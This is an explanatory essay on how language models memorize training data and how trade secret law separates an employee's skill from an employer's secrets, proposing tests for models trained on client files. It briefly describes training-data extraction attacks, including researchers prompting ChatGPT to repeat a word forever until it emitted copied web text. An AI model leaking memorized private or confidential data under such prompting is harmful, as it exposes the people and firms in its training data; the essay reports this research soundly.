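# Separating general learned skill from memorized specific content in language models

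## What a language model learns and what it can repeat

A language model is a computer program that continues text. After its developer trains it on a very large collection of documents, it can answer questions, write code or draft a contract. Training gives the model general skills, which carry over to problems that were not in its training data, and specific content, meaning particular passages, facts, figures or methods that came from identifiable documents. An expert witness, an auditor or a company whose files were in the training data may have to judge whether a given answer came from general skill or from specific content.

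The generative models people actually use memorize a meaningful amount of their training data, but they also do more than memorize. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) report in *The Files are in the Computer* that some litigants and scholars disagree, thinking either that the models only memorize or that they memorize almost nothing. How much a particular model has memorized, and whether a given answer comes from memorized text or general skill, are empirical questions.

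### How text goes in and comes out

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, it estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. It calculates these probabilities using numbers called weights, which start out random. A large model has billions of them. During training, a program goes through the documents, compares the model's prediction at each point with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights to make that token a little more probable next time. The program makes this adjustment in the same way whether the token follows from a rule of grammar or is part of a stranger's telephone number.

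*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) points out that, in principle, a model that had memorized what follows every passage in its training data would score perfectly on the training objective. In practice, models learn general rules sooner. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* explains that training adjusts a model more often and more consistently toward structure that many examples share than toward the quirks of a single example.

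To find the probability of a whole phrase, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

$$\Pr(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Cooper and Grimmelmann imagine a model that has seen many fairy tales. Given "Once upon a", it assigns "time" a probability of 0.95 and "midnight" a small probability, because Poe's "The Raven" begins that way. If the next words "there", "lived", "a" and "king" then had invented probabilities of 0.40, 0.50, 0.90 and 0.20, the whole continuation "time there lived a king" would have a probability of 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.20, or about 0.034.

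What the user sees depends on how the software picks from these probabilities. With sampling, it draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, and the king turns up about once in 29 tries. With greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable token. If "princess" had a probability of 0.25 and "king" 0.20, greedy decoding would write "princess" every time. A setting called temperature makes sampling more or less random. Depending on these settings, the same weights can produce a given sentence always, sometimes or never, so a test that records one answer without the settings establishes little.

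Multiplying the token probabilities also explains why long verbatim passages are strong evidence of memorization. If each of 50 tokens had an even chance of being right, all 50 would be right less than once in a quadrillion tries. At 0.99 per token, all 50 would be right about 60% of the time. A model that reliably reproduces a long passage must therefore have been close to certain at nearly every step. Some text, such as a run of consecutive numbers, is that predictable even to someone who has never seen it, so showing memorization also requires a matched control, meaning comparable text known to be absent from the training data.

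### Memorization, regurgitation, extraction, reconstruction

Lawyers and engineers have used the words "memorization," "regurgitation" and "extraction" loosely, and Cooper and Grimmelmann's definitions are the ones most worth keeping. By their definition, a model has memorized a piece of training data when a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it can be reconstructed from the model by any means, including techniques nobody has invented yet. A model regurgitates the data when its output is such a copy, whether or not the user wanted one. Extraction is regurgitation that the user set out to cause. Every regurgitation shows that the model had memorized something, but a model can memorize something without ever regurgitating it.

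Memorization happens during training, while regurgitation and extraction happen when somebody uses the finished model. In late 2023, researchers led by a team at Google DeepMind asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped and produced other text, some of it copied from the web, including a biography of the novelist Holly Black. OpenAI soon changed its system to resist this technique. Cooper and Grimmelmann are surely right that the model had already memorized the biography and the researchers had only found a way to extract it. So a model that regurgitates nothing in tests may still have memorized a good deal.

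An examiner also cannot find memorized text by inspecting a model's weights, because what the model has learned is spread across them and any one weight may contribute to many unrelated things. Extraction measures memorization only indirectly. Some researchers doubt that extracted text shows memorization inside the model, because models can also reproduce real text word for word when it was not in their training data. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) goes a little too far in calling this inference "uncontroversial" in machine learning. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), who cite these doubts in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, address the problem with a matched control.

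The same paper uses a definition better suited to testing. A model has memorized a training sequence if it gives the sequence a higher probability than general predictability explains, which indicates that the weights encode information about it. A memorized sequence can still be so improbable that no user would ever see it. Cooper and colleagues call a memorized sequence "extractable" only if a tester can almost certainly obtain it within a realistic number of tries.

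### Recall from the weights and retrieval

Text in an answer can come from the prompt rather than the weights. Many products search when the user asks a question, fetch a document from the web or a client's own archive, and place it in the prompt, where the model can copy or paraphrase it. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026), a trade-press explainer, notes that the result looks the same to the reader but raises different legal issues. These concern the training data and the model when the text is recalled from the weights, and the crawler, the index and the product when it is retrieved. CNN's May 2026 complaint against the AI search company Perplexity described a browser assistant that reproduced a paywalled article while the subscription notice was still on the screen.

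An examiner therefore needs either a log of everything that went into the prompt or a version of the model without its search tools. Even with a log, the examiner may not know where an answer came from, because a model with a document in its prompt may still answer from its weights. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on prompts that contradicted known facts. For capitals and official languages, the memorized answer competed with the one in the prompt. Models with 1.4 billion weights or more could recall at least 85% of these facts unaided. When asked who wrote a book, some smaller models followed the prompt because they had no memorized answer.

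### Three kinds of learned thing

*FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset for studying how models acquire knowledge, separates verbatim memorization from factual memorization, in which a model reproduces the content in entirely different words. It also has a category for style. Verbatim text, facts and general skill are three kinds of thing a model can learn, and they need different tests.

- **A passage, word for word.** GPT-4 continued a *New York Times* investigation of the taxi trade for several paragraphs with only scattered changes. Where the newspaper had "its signature yellow cabs", the model wrote "its yellow cabs".
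- **A particular fact or method, in any wording.** GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, completed "My address is 1 Main Street, San Francisco CA" with 94107, a correct zip code for the city. A method can travel the same way: a model might pick up from a repair firm's manuals the order in which its engineers check a failing pump, and give that order in sentences that appear in no manual.
- **A skill.** A model can translate a letter that somebody wrote this morning.

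Facts and methods cause most of the difficulty. The best-developed tests look for copied text, so they miss facts and methods, which have no fixed wording to match. Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition also excludes them because it requires a near-exact copy. *FictionalQA* finds that models very often learn a fact without memorizing verbatim any document that contains it. A search for copied sentences can therefore find nothing even when the fact came directly from the disputed files.

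A fact may also have more than one possible source, either because it appears in thousands of documents or because a skilled reader could work it out. In the GPT-2 paper, Carlini and colleagues address part of this by counting how many training documents contain a string. The fewer there are, the more troubling it is that a model can produce the string. The spelling of a common word appears in countless documents and belongs to nobody, whereas a private person's phone number may appear in only one. The same paper points out that counting can miss confidential information in company files, since a firm may mention an unreleased product hundreds of times in its internal documents while the name remains confidential.

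Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that "models learn only patterns" is a weaker defence than it seems, because a pattern can be as general as the width of a high-definition video frame or as specific as which word follows "widely" in the first sentence of a Douglas Adams novel. Enough of these specific patterns make up the whole novel. Cooper and Grimmelmann place memorization at one end of a continuum of ways to learn, and consider any dividing line somewhat arbitrary. Repeating a page verbatim is at that end, and translating is near the other. Knowing the order of checks on the pump is somewhere in the middle, and people will disagree about where.

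General skill and memorized content seem to be entangled, so a better model probably could not simply discard what it has memorized. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* gives the example of a penguin, which differs from other birds in so many ways that a model does better to memorize it as an exception than to change its general picture of birds to fit it. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that the memorization effect is strongest in factual question answering, where it grows with model size.

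### How the subject arose

Around 2020, many researchers assumed that large models did not significantly memorize individual documents. A model that has memorized its training data should predict that data much better than new text, but large models predicted it only slightly better. GPT-2's average prediction error was about 10% lower on its training data than on text it had not seen.

A paper by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, released in December 2020 and presented at a security conference in 2021, showed memorization in GPT-2 that average measures had concealed. They generated text from the model in three ways and ranked the results by six measures, most of which looked for text to which GPT-2 assigned a much higher probability than expected from a reference, such as a smaller model or a file-compression program. They took 100 samples from each of the 18 combinations and found that 604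 of the 1,800 were memorized training text. They confirmed this with the help of OpenAI, the only party that had the data. Most of the memorized text was dull, such as news headlines, error logs and licence terms, but 32 samples held contact details and 35 held long random-looking strings that no general skill could have produced. Some of the memorized text appeared in only one training document.

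How much memorized text GPT-2 repeated also depended on the prompt. Under greedy decoding, it continued "3.14159" with 25 correct digits of pi and "pi is 3.14159" with 799.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured how often models repeat their training data. The study used the GPT-Neo models, whose training data is public. It prompted each model with the opening of a training passage and counted a success only if greedy decoding produced the next 50 tokens (about 25 words) exactly. Three factors raised the success rate.

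| Factor | What they found |
|---|---|
| Duplication | The more often a passage recurred in the training data, from 2 copies up to 900, the more likely it was to come out |
| Model size | Ten times as many weights added about 19 percentage points |
| Length of the prompt | 33% of passages came out after 50 tokens of prompt, 65% after 450 |

The percentages come from a sample that deliberately over-represented repeated passages, so they show the direction and strength of each effect but are a poor measure of how much of its training data a model has memorized overall. The overall estimate for the model with 6 billion weights was at least 1%. Duplication and model size affect what a model memorizes, while prompt length affects only what a tester can extract.

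*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) also finds that memorization rises with size within a family of models, but the rate varies widely between families, and more capable models do not necessarily memorize at a higher rate. Finding out how much a particular model has memorized therefore requires testing it, because its size and reputation are not enough to tell. Such tests matter more now than they did for GPT-2. Rijo reports that in January 2026 Stanford researchers extracted near-complete books from commercial systems, including one unbroken stretch of 9,070 words.

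### Two disputes

Authors, musicians and newspapers want to know whether a model contains their works. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) counts more than a hundred pending copyright suits over generative AI. The first courts to ask whether the model itself holds a copy have disagreed. A Munich court found that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, while an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not contain copies of Getty's photographs. These cases depend largely on whether a work's expression was copied, and a properly controlled verbatim match is strong evidence of that.

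The other dispute concerns companies that use a supplier's model in their own work. Carlini and colleagues raised the risk in 2020, with the example of an email autocomplete feature that Google had trained on users' private messages. An insurer, for instance, might upload its claims files to a supplier's model and have its staff correct the model's drafts. If the supplier trains on the files and corrections, its next version may be better at insurance work in general, which the insurer could hardly call theft. But it may also have learned the insurer's own rule for which claims to settle early. A competitor who asks the right question could then get that rule in different words, and a search for copied sentences would not detect it.

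## How courts separate an employee's know-how from an employer's secrets

The insurer in that example would probably sue for misappropriation of a trade secret. The defendant in such a suit is usually a person, such as an engineer or a salesman, who has joined a competitor and uses what they learned in their old job. Courts have spent more than a century deciding how much of that knowledge the person may use, and a model that has learned from a client's files raises much the same question.

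### What the employer has to prove

In the United States, a company can sue under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 or under its state's version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model statute that most states have adopted. Either way, it has to prove that it had a trade secret and that the defendant misappropriated it.

Both statutes define a trade secret in much the same way. The information must have economic value because competitors do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means, and the owner must make reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The Federal Circuit noted in *Applied Predictive Technologies, Inc. v. MarketDial, Inc.* (2026) that proper means include independent discovery and reverse engineering, which is working back from a finished product to how it was made. A trade secret therefore does not give its owner a monopoly, and a rival who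 arrives at the same formula by proper means is not liable to the owner.

Misappropriation means acquiring a secret by improper means, such as theft, bribery or a breach of a duty of secrecy. It also covers using or disclosing a secret when one knew, or had reason to know, that it came with such a duty. Murphy (2023), in *Can't Get It Out of My Head*, points out that a person can infringe a patent or copyright without knowing it exists, but liability for a trade secret requires some knowing act. An employee's duty of secrecy usually comes from the job itself. In *Ed Nowogroski Ins., Inc. v. Rucker* (1999), the Supreme Court of Washington held that even a former employee who never agreed not to compete must keep the old employer's secrets.

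Most of the argument is about whether there was a secret at all. American courts have long weighed six factors from the 1939 *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of the case law: how widely outsiders know the information, how many insiders know it, what the owner does to guard it, how valuable it is, how much effort or money went into developing it, and how hard it would be for others to get it honestly.

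### What stays with the employee

The law lets employees keep much of what they learn at work. Hrdy (2019), in *The General Knowledge, Skill, and Experience Paradox*, reports that courts in all fifty states refuse to protect an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience as a trade secret, although no statute states this exclusion. The exclusion covers what employees learned on the job at the employer's expense as well as what they already knew. English law is similar. NIPC Law's *Trade Secrets* (2020) quotes Mr Justice Laddie, who thought in 1996 that it was "a bit misleading" to use the language of confidence for an employee's skill and expertise, which the employee may use for any employer.

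In *Wexler v. Greenberg* (1960), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania saw good arguments for and against restraining former employees. A firm has less reason to pay for research if departing staff can take every improvement with them, and it has to trust more people as it grows. But a worker whose old employer can restrain them has less bargaining power, and the most skilled workers would be the least free to practise their trade. The public also loses, because methods spread more slowly and fewer firms compete. After surveying English and American decisions, the court thought that the balance heavily favoured the worker.

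An employer that wants more protection than trade secret law gives has to negotiate a contract that bars the employee from competing for a reasonable time and within a reasonable area. Courts read such contracts closely, and they are reluctant to let an employer use trade secret law to get the same restriction when it never asked its staff to sign one.

### One employer's list, item by item

The two rules are easiest to see together in a case where an employer made many claims and won only some of them. SI Handling, a Pennsylvania company, made a conveyor called CARTRAC, in which a spinning tube between two rails drove small cars along a track. Auto factories used it to carry vehicle bodies between robots. In 1982 and 1983, several of the managers and engineers who had developed the factory version joined Heico and offered General Motors a competing system called ROBOTRAC.

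In *SI Handling Systems, Inc. v. Michael E. Heisley* (1985), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed fifteen of the many trade secrets the trial judge had found that SI Handling had. It upheld eight and rejected seven. The case was at an early stage, so "upheld" means only that SI Handling would probably win on that item at trial. A selection shows which kinds of information the judges accepted as likely trade secrets and which they did not.

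| What SI Handling claimed | Secret? | The court's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Its method of checking that drive tubes ran true | Yes | Its own competent engineers had adopted it only after years of making the product |
| Permitted variation in the size of the plugs that fit the tubes | Yes | Even the most precise measurement of a finished part does not reveal it |
| The friction figure used in design calculations | Yes | It included a safety margin that does not show in a working system |
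| A book of design formulas from its Japanese licensee | Yes | Some of the formulas rested on experimental data outside the public domain |
| Its costs and profit margins | Yes | Others in the industry could not readily obtain them |
| The names and prices of alternative bearing suppliers | No | The suppliers had every right to tell their customers |
| Which people at General Motors made the decisions | No | General Motors itself gave this out, and the contacts were goodwill |
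| A mechanism that the engineers devised but never showed SI Handling | No | A company can hardly run its business on something it has never seen |
| "Know-how" in systems engineering | No | Solving new problems and avoiding old mistakes are abilities of the employee |

Most of the successful claims are to something specific, such as a number, a formula or a procedure with steps. Specificity is not enough, though. The claim to the price of a bearing failed because third parties knew the price and were free to repeat it.

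The engineers argued that any competent engineer would check the tubes the same way. The judges asked why, in that case, SI Handling's competent engineers had taken so long to start. They were equally skeptical of an expert witness who testified that four outsiders could reproduce the whole system in 16 to 18 weeks by looking at it. ROBOTRAC had not tried this and had spent nearly a year recruiting people from SI Handling. What competent people actually did seems to me much better evidence here than an expert's account of what they could have done. When prompted on the witness stand, the same expert did produce SI Handling's exact efficiency figure, but apparently without accounting for the one component that made the figure unusual.

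The ruling on know-how matters most for separating skill from secrets. The trial judge had described the know-how as more than general skill because it came from SI Handling's own trial and error, experiments and investment. The Third Circuit accepted that the know-how was valuable and had been expensive to develop, but refused to protect it. In its view, a court can protect the recorded product of experience, such as the testing method or the formulas, but the experience itself goes with the employee. Otherwise, the judges said, quoting an earlier decision, no apprentice could ever become an entrepreneur, and the law would bring back "quasi-serfdom".

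I think this is the most useful distinction in the cases, although it gets harder to apply the longer someone works with a formula. Judge Adams, who agreed with the result but wrote separately, worried about high-technology jobs in which an employee's skill and the employer's advantage are "inextricably related". The trial judge had thought it virtually impossible for these engineers to work on such conveyors without using what they knew, and had barred them from the work altogether. The appeals court sent that order back for reconsideration. The judges remarked that someone who knows that Los Angeles is west of Chicago should not have to consult a map before setting out. They also preferred orders that last only as long as honest development would have taken.

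### Who developed it, and whether it comes apart

Greenberg won *Wexler v. Greenberg*, although a test for copying would have favoured his former employer, Buckingham Wax. He was its chief chemist from 1949 to 1957, and spent half his time analysing competitors' cleaners and floor finishes, duplicating them and adjusting the results for colour, odour or thickness. He then joined Brite Products, a Buckingham customer that stopped buying these products and began making them. Laboratory analysis showed that the two companies' formulas were substantially identical, and Brite kept the same cans and labels.

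The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania ruled for Greenberg. It assumed that the formulas were trade secrets and asked whether he owed Buckingham a duty to keep them secret. An employee implicitly promises to guard a secret that the employer already has and shares with him. But Greenberg had developed the formulas himself, in the routine course of his job and without special research, supervision or expense, and they were part of his own technical knowledge and skill. The judges contrasted this with a Massachusetts case in which a company had assigned six engineers to research a single problem for six months, and the court barred the engineers from using the answer.

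The employee's earlier career probably helped his case. He had a master's degree in chemistry and had run his own firms making the same kinds of product. An employer cannot easily claim as its secret something that an employee already knew when he was hired.

Not every chemist can safely rely on *Wexler*. One judge dissented, and the majority's reasoning has a weakness. The majority relied on a finding that Greenberg never conducted experiments, but its own footnote describes the floor finishes as the result of a series of experiments lasting almost three years. Greenberg had also signed no agreement. Murphy cites research estimating that about 57% of American workers now definitely or probably work under a nondisclosure agreement, and many employment contracts also give the employer whatever the employee invents.

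English judges have put more weight on whether the information can be separated from everything else the employee knows. The Chancery Division's *Faccenda Chicken Ltd v Fowler* (1984) concerned a company that sold fresh chicken to butchers and caterers from refrigerated vans. Its sales manager left to start a rival business, and several of the van salesmen followed. Within a few weeks of starting at Faccenda, each salesman had learned his customers, route and delivery times, and what each customer usually ordered and paid. The contracts had no terms on using this information after employment ended.

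The case summary *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* quotes Goulding J, who divided what a departing employee knows into three classes. An employee may always use trivial or public information for others, but never specific trade secrets, even if he had to learn them by heart. The third class is confidential information that, once learned, stays in his head and becomes part of his skill. He may not use it for anyone else while employed, but he may use it to compete with his old employer after he leaves. The chicken salesmen's knowledge was of this third kind, so the company lost. Brightmine's *Employment law cases* records that the Court of Appeal agreed.

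According to *Nature of Confidentiality in Information*, a summary of the appeal, the judges named four things to consider: the nature of the job, the nature of the information, whether the employer had impressed its confidentiality on the employee, and whether it could easily be isolated from what the employee was free to use. Cross J had used the idea of isolation earlier, in *Printers and Finishers Limited v Holloway*, a 1965 case about a method of printing with fibres. He asked whether the knowledge was a separate part of what the employee knew, which a person of ordinary honesty and intelligence would recognise as the old employer's property. Particular features of the factory's machinery failed this test because they were too mixed up with the employee's general grasp of the process, and he might well not have realised that they were peculiar to that factory.

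This test is humane, but the more an employer's methods are part of the daily work, the harder it is to isolate any one of them, and the weaker the employer's claim becomes.

### Saying what the secret is

An employer can lose before a court reaches any of these questions if it fails to identify the secret. Applied Predictive Technologies sells software for designing and analysing business experiments. In 2015, John Stoddard was on a team at the consulting firm McKinsey that evaluated the software for clients. He passed some of Applied Predictive Technologies' documents to Morgan Davis, a consultant at another firm, and the two then founded MarketDial, a direct competitor.

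The claimant lost despite these favourable facts. It claimed fourteen categories of information as trade secrets, including a deployment guide, a briefing for partners and customised data feeds, but described them only in general terms. When the defendants asked for judgment without a trial, it answered with long strings of citations to more than 200 exhibits. The trial judge declined to piece together a trade secret from those exhibits, and the Federal Circuit agreed in January 2026.

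Lawyers call this the particularity requirement. Utah, whose law applied alongside the federal statute, does not require "particularity" as such, but the plaintiff must still define the secret well enough for a judge or jury to decide whether it meets the statutory definition. This seems right, because one can check whether competitors already know that a particular step comes before another, but not whether they already know "our deployment methods". A company that claims a compilation, meaning a combination of items, as its secret has to show which combination it is and why others could not readily put it together.

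The judges issued the ruling as nonprecedential, so it does not bind later courts. Still, Crouch (2026) writes in *No Do-Over* that trade secret litigation today demands clear boundaries and supporting evidence, and Faegre Drinker's *Federal appellate courts continue to require that trade secrets be defined* lists the decision with three other notable ones from 2025 and early 2026.

Defendants need the secrets defined as much as judges do. In the conveyor case, the trial judge forbade three engineers from "concepting" any car-on-track system. The appeals court disliked the word and doubted that any court could enforce such an order. Judge Adams observed that an employee may accept that his old employer has secrets and still be unable to tell them apart from what he is allowed to use.

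### What people carry in their heads

Some older cases applied a crude test under which an employee could use whatever he remembered but could not take the papers. A New York court wrote in 1911 that it had no power to make a man who changed jobs "wipe clean the slate of his memory". As late as 1958, a respected summary of American agency law allowed a former agent to use customers' names "retained in his memory".

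*Nowogroski* shows why most courts have abandoned the distinction between written and memorized information. Three insurance salesmen left a Seattle agency for a rival in 1993 and solicited its clients. The trial judge found that the client lists were trade secrets but awarded nothing for Darwin Rieck's fifty largest clients, because Rieck said he knew them well enough not to need a list. Rieck owed $5,969.50 for his other clients, while his colleague Jerry Kiser owed $73,306 for essentially the same conduct.

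The Supreme Court of Washington held that distinguishing memorized from recorded information made no sense. The trade secrets statute protects information, including methods and techniques, and information is the same whether it is on a disc, on a blueprint or in somebody's head. The judges quoted a treatise's criticism that the old distinction favored employees with good memories over forgetful ones. They acknowledged that courts were divided. Georgia, for example, protected only lists in tangible form.

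Rieck lost and the chicken salesmen won, although he knew his clients much as they knew theirs. One difference is that the Seattle agency had paid hundreds of thousands of dollars for books of clients and had told its staff in a manual that client information was confidential, whereas the chicken company's contracts did not address this. I suspect the larger reason is that the insurance salesmen did not contest the finding that the lists were trade secrets. The Washington court stated the rule that employees keep their general knowledge, skill and experience, but it therefore did not need to decide whether these included knowing one's fifty best clients.

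But courts in both countries treat it as wrongful to memorize information in order to take it away. The amount of information someone has can be evidence of how they got it. In *Travel Counsellors v Trailfinders* (2021), a former employee of one travel company had given another a list of the names, addresses, email addresses and telephone numbers of 313 people. The law firm Wiggin reports that the English Court of Appeal agreed that this was too much for one person to remember, so at least some of it had probably come from the old employer's database, and some of it had.

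The law remains unsettled for the many cases in which employees remember information they never set out to memorize. Neither the uniform statute nor the federal one mentions remembered information in defining misappropriation. Murphy argues that courts went wrong early on by asking whether remembered information could be a trade secret instead of whether the employee had done something wrongful. He distinguishes between deliberately memorizing information, remembering it along with its source, remembering it without its source, and mistaking it for one's own idea. An employee who has honestly forgotten where an idea came from does not know, and may have no reason to know, that it came with a duty of secrecy. On Murphy's reading of the statutes, that employee should often escape liability. He finds that courts apply the knowledge requirement inconsistently and that some ignore it.

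### Hrdy's paradox

The cases are in tension. Hrdy points out that trade secret law encourages employers to share their secrets with employees, so long as they take reasonable precautions, but the information loses its protection if it becomes part of the employees' general knowledge, skill and experience. Employees' daily use of a shared secret is how it would become part of their skill.

Her answer returns to the exclusion's original purpose, which was to let people improve their skills in one job and take them to the next. Trade secret law did not cover information that an employee needed to keep working in her profession. Hrdy finds that many courts today check only whether outsiders know the information or whether the employee knew it before taking the job, and treat it as protectable if neither is true. She wants courts to consider separately whether the information has become part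 of the employee's general skill, because some information is secret to one company but still free for its former staff to use. In Greenberg's case, for example, the court assumed that the formulas were secrets and let him use them anyway.

But what counts as "needed in order to go on working" depends on how narrowly one describes the profession. An engineer probably needs SI Handling's formulas if the profession is designing conveyors driven by spinning tubes, but not if it is mechanical engineering. If courts choose the narrow description, the most specialised staff could leave with the most valuable secrets, and employers would respond by telling them less, which was the worry about trust in *Wexler*. The Third Circuit's distinction between recorded methods and the ability that produced them also removes much of the paradox, because an employer can show staff a formula without the formula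 becoming their skill.

Murphy's approach is a rival solution that leaves the definition of a secret alone and looks to the employee's state of mind. This helps innocent employees, but it might favor people with bad memories, whereas the old memory rule favored people with good ones. It seems to leave a conscientious employee who remembers exactly where she learned a method most exposed to liability, while a colleague with a vaguer memory escapes it.

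I think Hrdy is right that courts should answer the question about skill separately. They still need something like the distinction between a recorded method and an ability, or the exclusion would remove protection from too many secrets.

### Contracts about memory, and the European rule

Companies that share confidential material with each other sometimes agree in advance on what the recipient's staff may reuse. A residuals clause in a nondisclosure agreement allows the staff to use ideas and know-how that remain in their "unaided memory" after they have had authorized access to the other side's information. Such clauses commonly exclude anything a person memorized on purpose for reuse, and many grant no rights under patents or copyrights.

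The recipient wants the clause because it cannot police what its engineers remember. The danger for the owner is that what they remember can include specific secrets, not just general skill. A single temperature or pricing threshold may be the whole secret, and it is easy to remember. The clause can therefore restore by agreement the old memory rule that the Washington court rejected, because using remembered information is not misappropriation if the owner has consented. A company with short, valuable secrets should refuse the clause or list those secrets as exceptions. Murphy nevertheless thinks agreements between businesses are a good example of how the law should treat employees who remember things. These clauses were written for people, and a supplier that relied on one for a model would need a very broad reading of "memory".

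In the European Union, the legislation itself protects employees. Article 1(3) of the 2016 Trade Secrets Directive rules out using the directive as a ground for restricting their mobility. This includes limiting their use of information that is not a trade secret (point (a)) or of "experience and skills honestly acquired in the normal course of their employment" (point (b)). If skill were only what remains after subtracting the trade secrets, point (b) would add nothing to point (a). The natural reading is that some of what an employee has learned stays free to use even if it might otherwise count as secret, which is close to Hrdy's position.

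English lawyers have had to reconcile this wording with *Faccenda* because the United Kingdom implemented the directive in 2018. In the Trailfinders case, the trial judge held that the directive's definition of a trade secret covered absorbed information as well as specific trade secrets. *The Trade Secrets Regulations and Faccenda Class 2 Information*, a post on the barristers' blog Panopticon, called this surprising, since absorbed information is a separate class because it can become part of an employee's skill. The post argues that such information, if honestly acquired, is not a trade secret under the directive, and that former employees are free to use it. This argument would not protect an employee who copied the customer database before leaving.

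## Turning the legal line into questions a test can answer

Court cases about employees are a better guide to what an examiner should look for in a model than to what its supplier may do with what the model learned. The Third Circuit's distinction between a recorded method and the ability that produced it applies to a model as well as to a conveyor engineer, and an examiner can test for either. An employee who honestly absorbed a method at work has a fair argument for using it in the next job. A supplier whose model absorbed the same method from a client's files has a weaker one, because courts left skill free largely so that people could earn a living, which a model does not have to do.

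### The legal factors as questions about a model

Most of what judges weigh in an employee's case has a counterpart that a tester can examine.

| What a court considers | Question about the model | How the answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Do competitors know it, or could they readily find it out? | Would a model trained without this source produce it? | Another firm's confidential files may have supplied it |
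| Is it specific? | Can the claimant write the item down so that others can check an answer against it? | A vague item matches almost anything |
| Is it general skill? | Does the ability carry over to cases the source did not contain? | A secret rule carries over too |
| Does it come apart from the rest of what the person knows? | Can the developer remove it and leave other abilities intact? | The removal method may be at fault |
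| Did it come from the claimant? | Does the model repeat the source's errors and arbitrary choices? | Other firms may make the same ones |

A claim also depends on whether the client guarded the item and whether the supplier knew of a duty to keep it secret. Tests of the model can't answer these questions, so an examiner relies on contracts, emails and access logs.

The trade secret statutes do not define "readily ascertainable". Most courts consider the time, effort and expense that someone would need to get the information, as Sprankling explains in *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*. He expects them to start measuring that effort by what AI can do. In one of his examples, a court protected a fireworks company's list of likely customers, which had taken hundreds of hours of cold calls to compile. If a public model could now put the list together in a minute, the company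 would probably lose the case. Sprankling thinks a company that used AI to develop its secret may have to show that no public system would generate the same information from a similar prompt.

In this kind of comparison, the tester has to give both models the same prompt and keep the secret out of it, since a prompt can contain most of the answer. The comparison model needs a training cutoff earlier than any leak, because otherwise it may produce the item only because the defendant's own product revealed it. The comparison model also has to single out the item. If a firm's secret is a threshold of $8,000, a model that offers every round figure up to $20,000 has not identified the secret, since a competitor would still not know which figure to use.

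The claim against MarketDial failed because it wasn't specific enough, and the AI company xAI has run into the same problem. It argued that a California law requiring summaries of training data would force it to reveal trade secrets. The European American Chamber of Commerce New York reports that the court accepted that a dataset could be a secret in principle, but found that xAI had not identified any particular dataset or way of cleaning one. A claimant who wants a model tested should write down something that could turn out to be false, such as "check the seal before the impeller", before anyone prompts the model. Otherwise the claimant can fit the description of the secret to whatever the model outputs.

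Dinneen and Vagle (2026), in *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, doubt that most of what a supplier gains from its clients can take this form. They think the value usually lies in generalized knowledge gathered from millions of words of prompts and files, no single piece of which is secret. If they are right, a client may lose a lot of valuable knowledge to its supplier without having a trade secret claim.

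Shared errors and arbitrary choices are useful evidence of copying because skill does not explain them. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, describes a case in which the software company Autodesk survived a motion to dismiss because a rival's products had the same odd bugs as its own. In another, WeRide, a developer of self-driving cars, won an early order against a company founded by its former chief executive. An expert testified that nobody could have independently developed the rival's driving abilities in ten weeks, as the rival had. The rival had also mounted its radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did, while most competitors used the bumper or the mirror. Speed is weaker evidence against a developer of language models, because the whole industry releases new abilities all the time, but an arbitrary choice like the radar's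 position would still suggest copying.

### Memorized or generalized, protected or free

Whether a model memorized or generalized something does not settle whether it belongs to the client or the supplier, as the insurer from the first section shows. Suppose the insurer's secret rule is to make an offer within a week if the claimant hires a lawyer in the first ten days and the expected cost is below $8,000, while other insurers investigate first.

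| | Free to use | Protected as a trade secret |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized | The compound-interest formula, exactly as a textbook prints it | The insurer's confidential table of reserves, figure for figure |
| Generalized | Writing a clear letter about a kind of damage that appears nowhere in the insurer's files | The early-settlement rule, applied to a claim that appears nowhere in the insurer's files |

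The model may have memorized the formula perfectly, but a model that never saw the insurer's files would produce it too. The model's letter-writing may well have improved at the insurer's expense, as the conveyor engineers' know-how did at SI Handling's, but the insurer has no specific item to write down and claim.

The settlement rule is the hard case. When given a new claim in which the claimant hired a lawyer on day 6 and the expected cost is $7,400, the model recommends an immediate offer. A search for copied text finds nothing, and the model passes a simple test of skill because it handled a problem it had not seen before. Both results are correct, but the model may still be applying the insurer's secret.

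To find out whether a model has learned the insurer's rule or ordinary practice, the tester needs cases where the two give different answers. The tester can move the lawyer to day 12, or raise the cost to $8,600, and see whether the advice changes. If the advice switches at ten days and at $8,000, and the advice of a model trained without the files does not, the first model has almost certainly learned the rule. If the first model only favours early offers on small claims, it has probably learned something any experienced claims handler would know.

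### Why a search for copied text suits copyright better

An author's copyright covers the expression in a work but not its ideas, procedures or methods. McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, traces this to an 1879 Supreme Court decision about a book that described a bookkeeping system. The copyright covered the book, but anyone could use the system. A competitor who put the settlement rule in its own words would not infringe copyright, but the new wording would make no difference under trade secret law.

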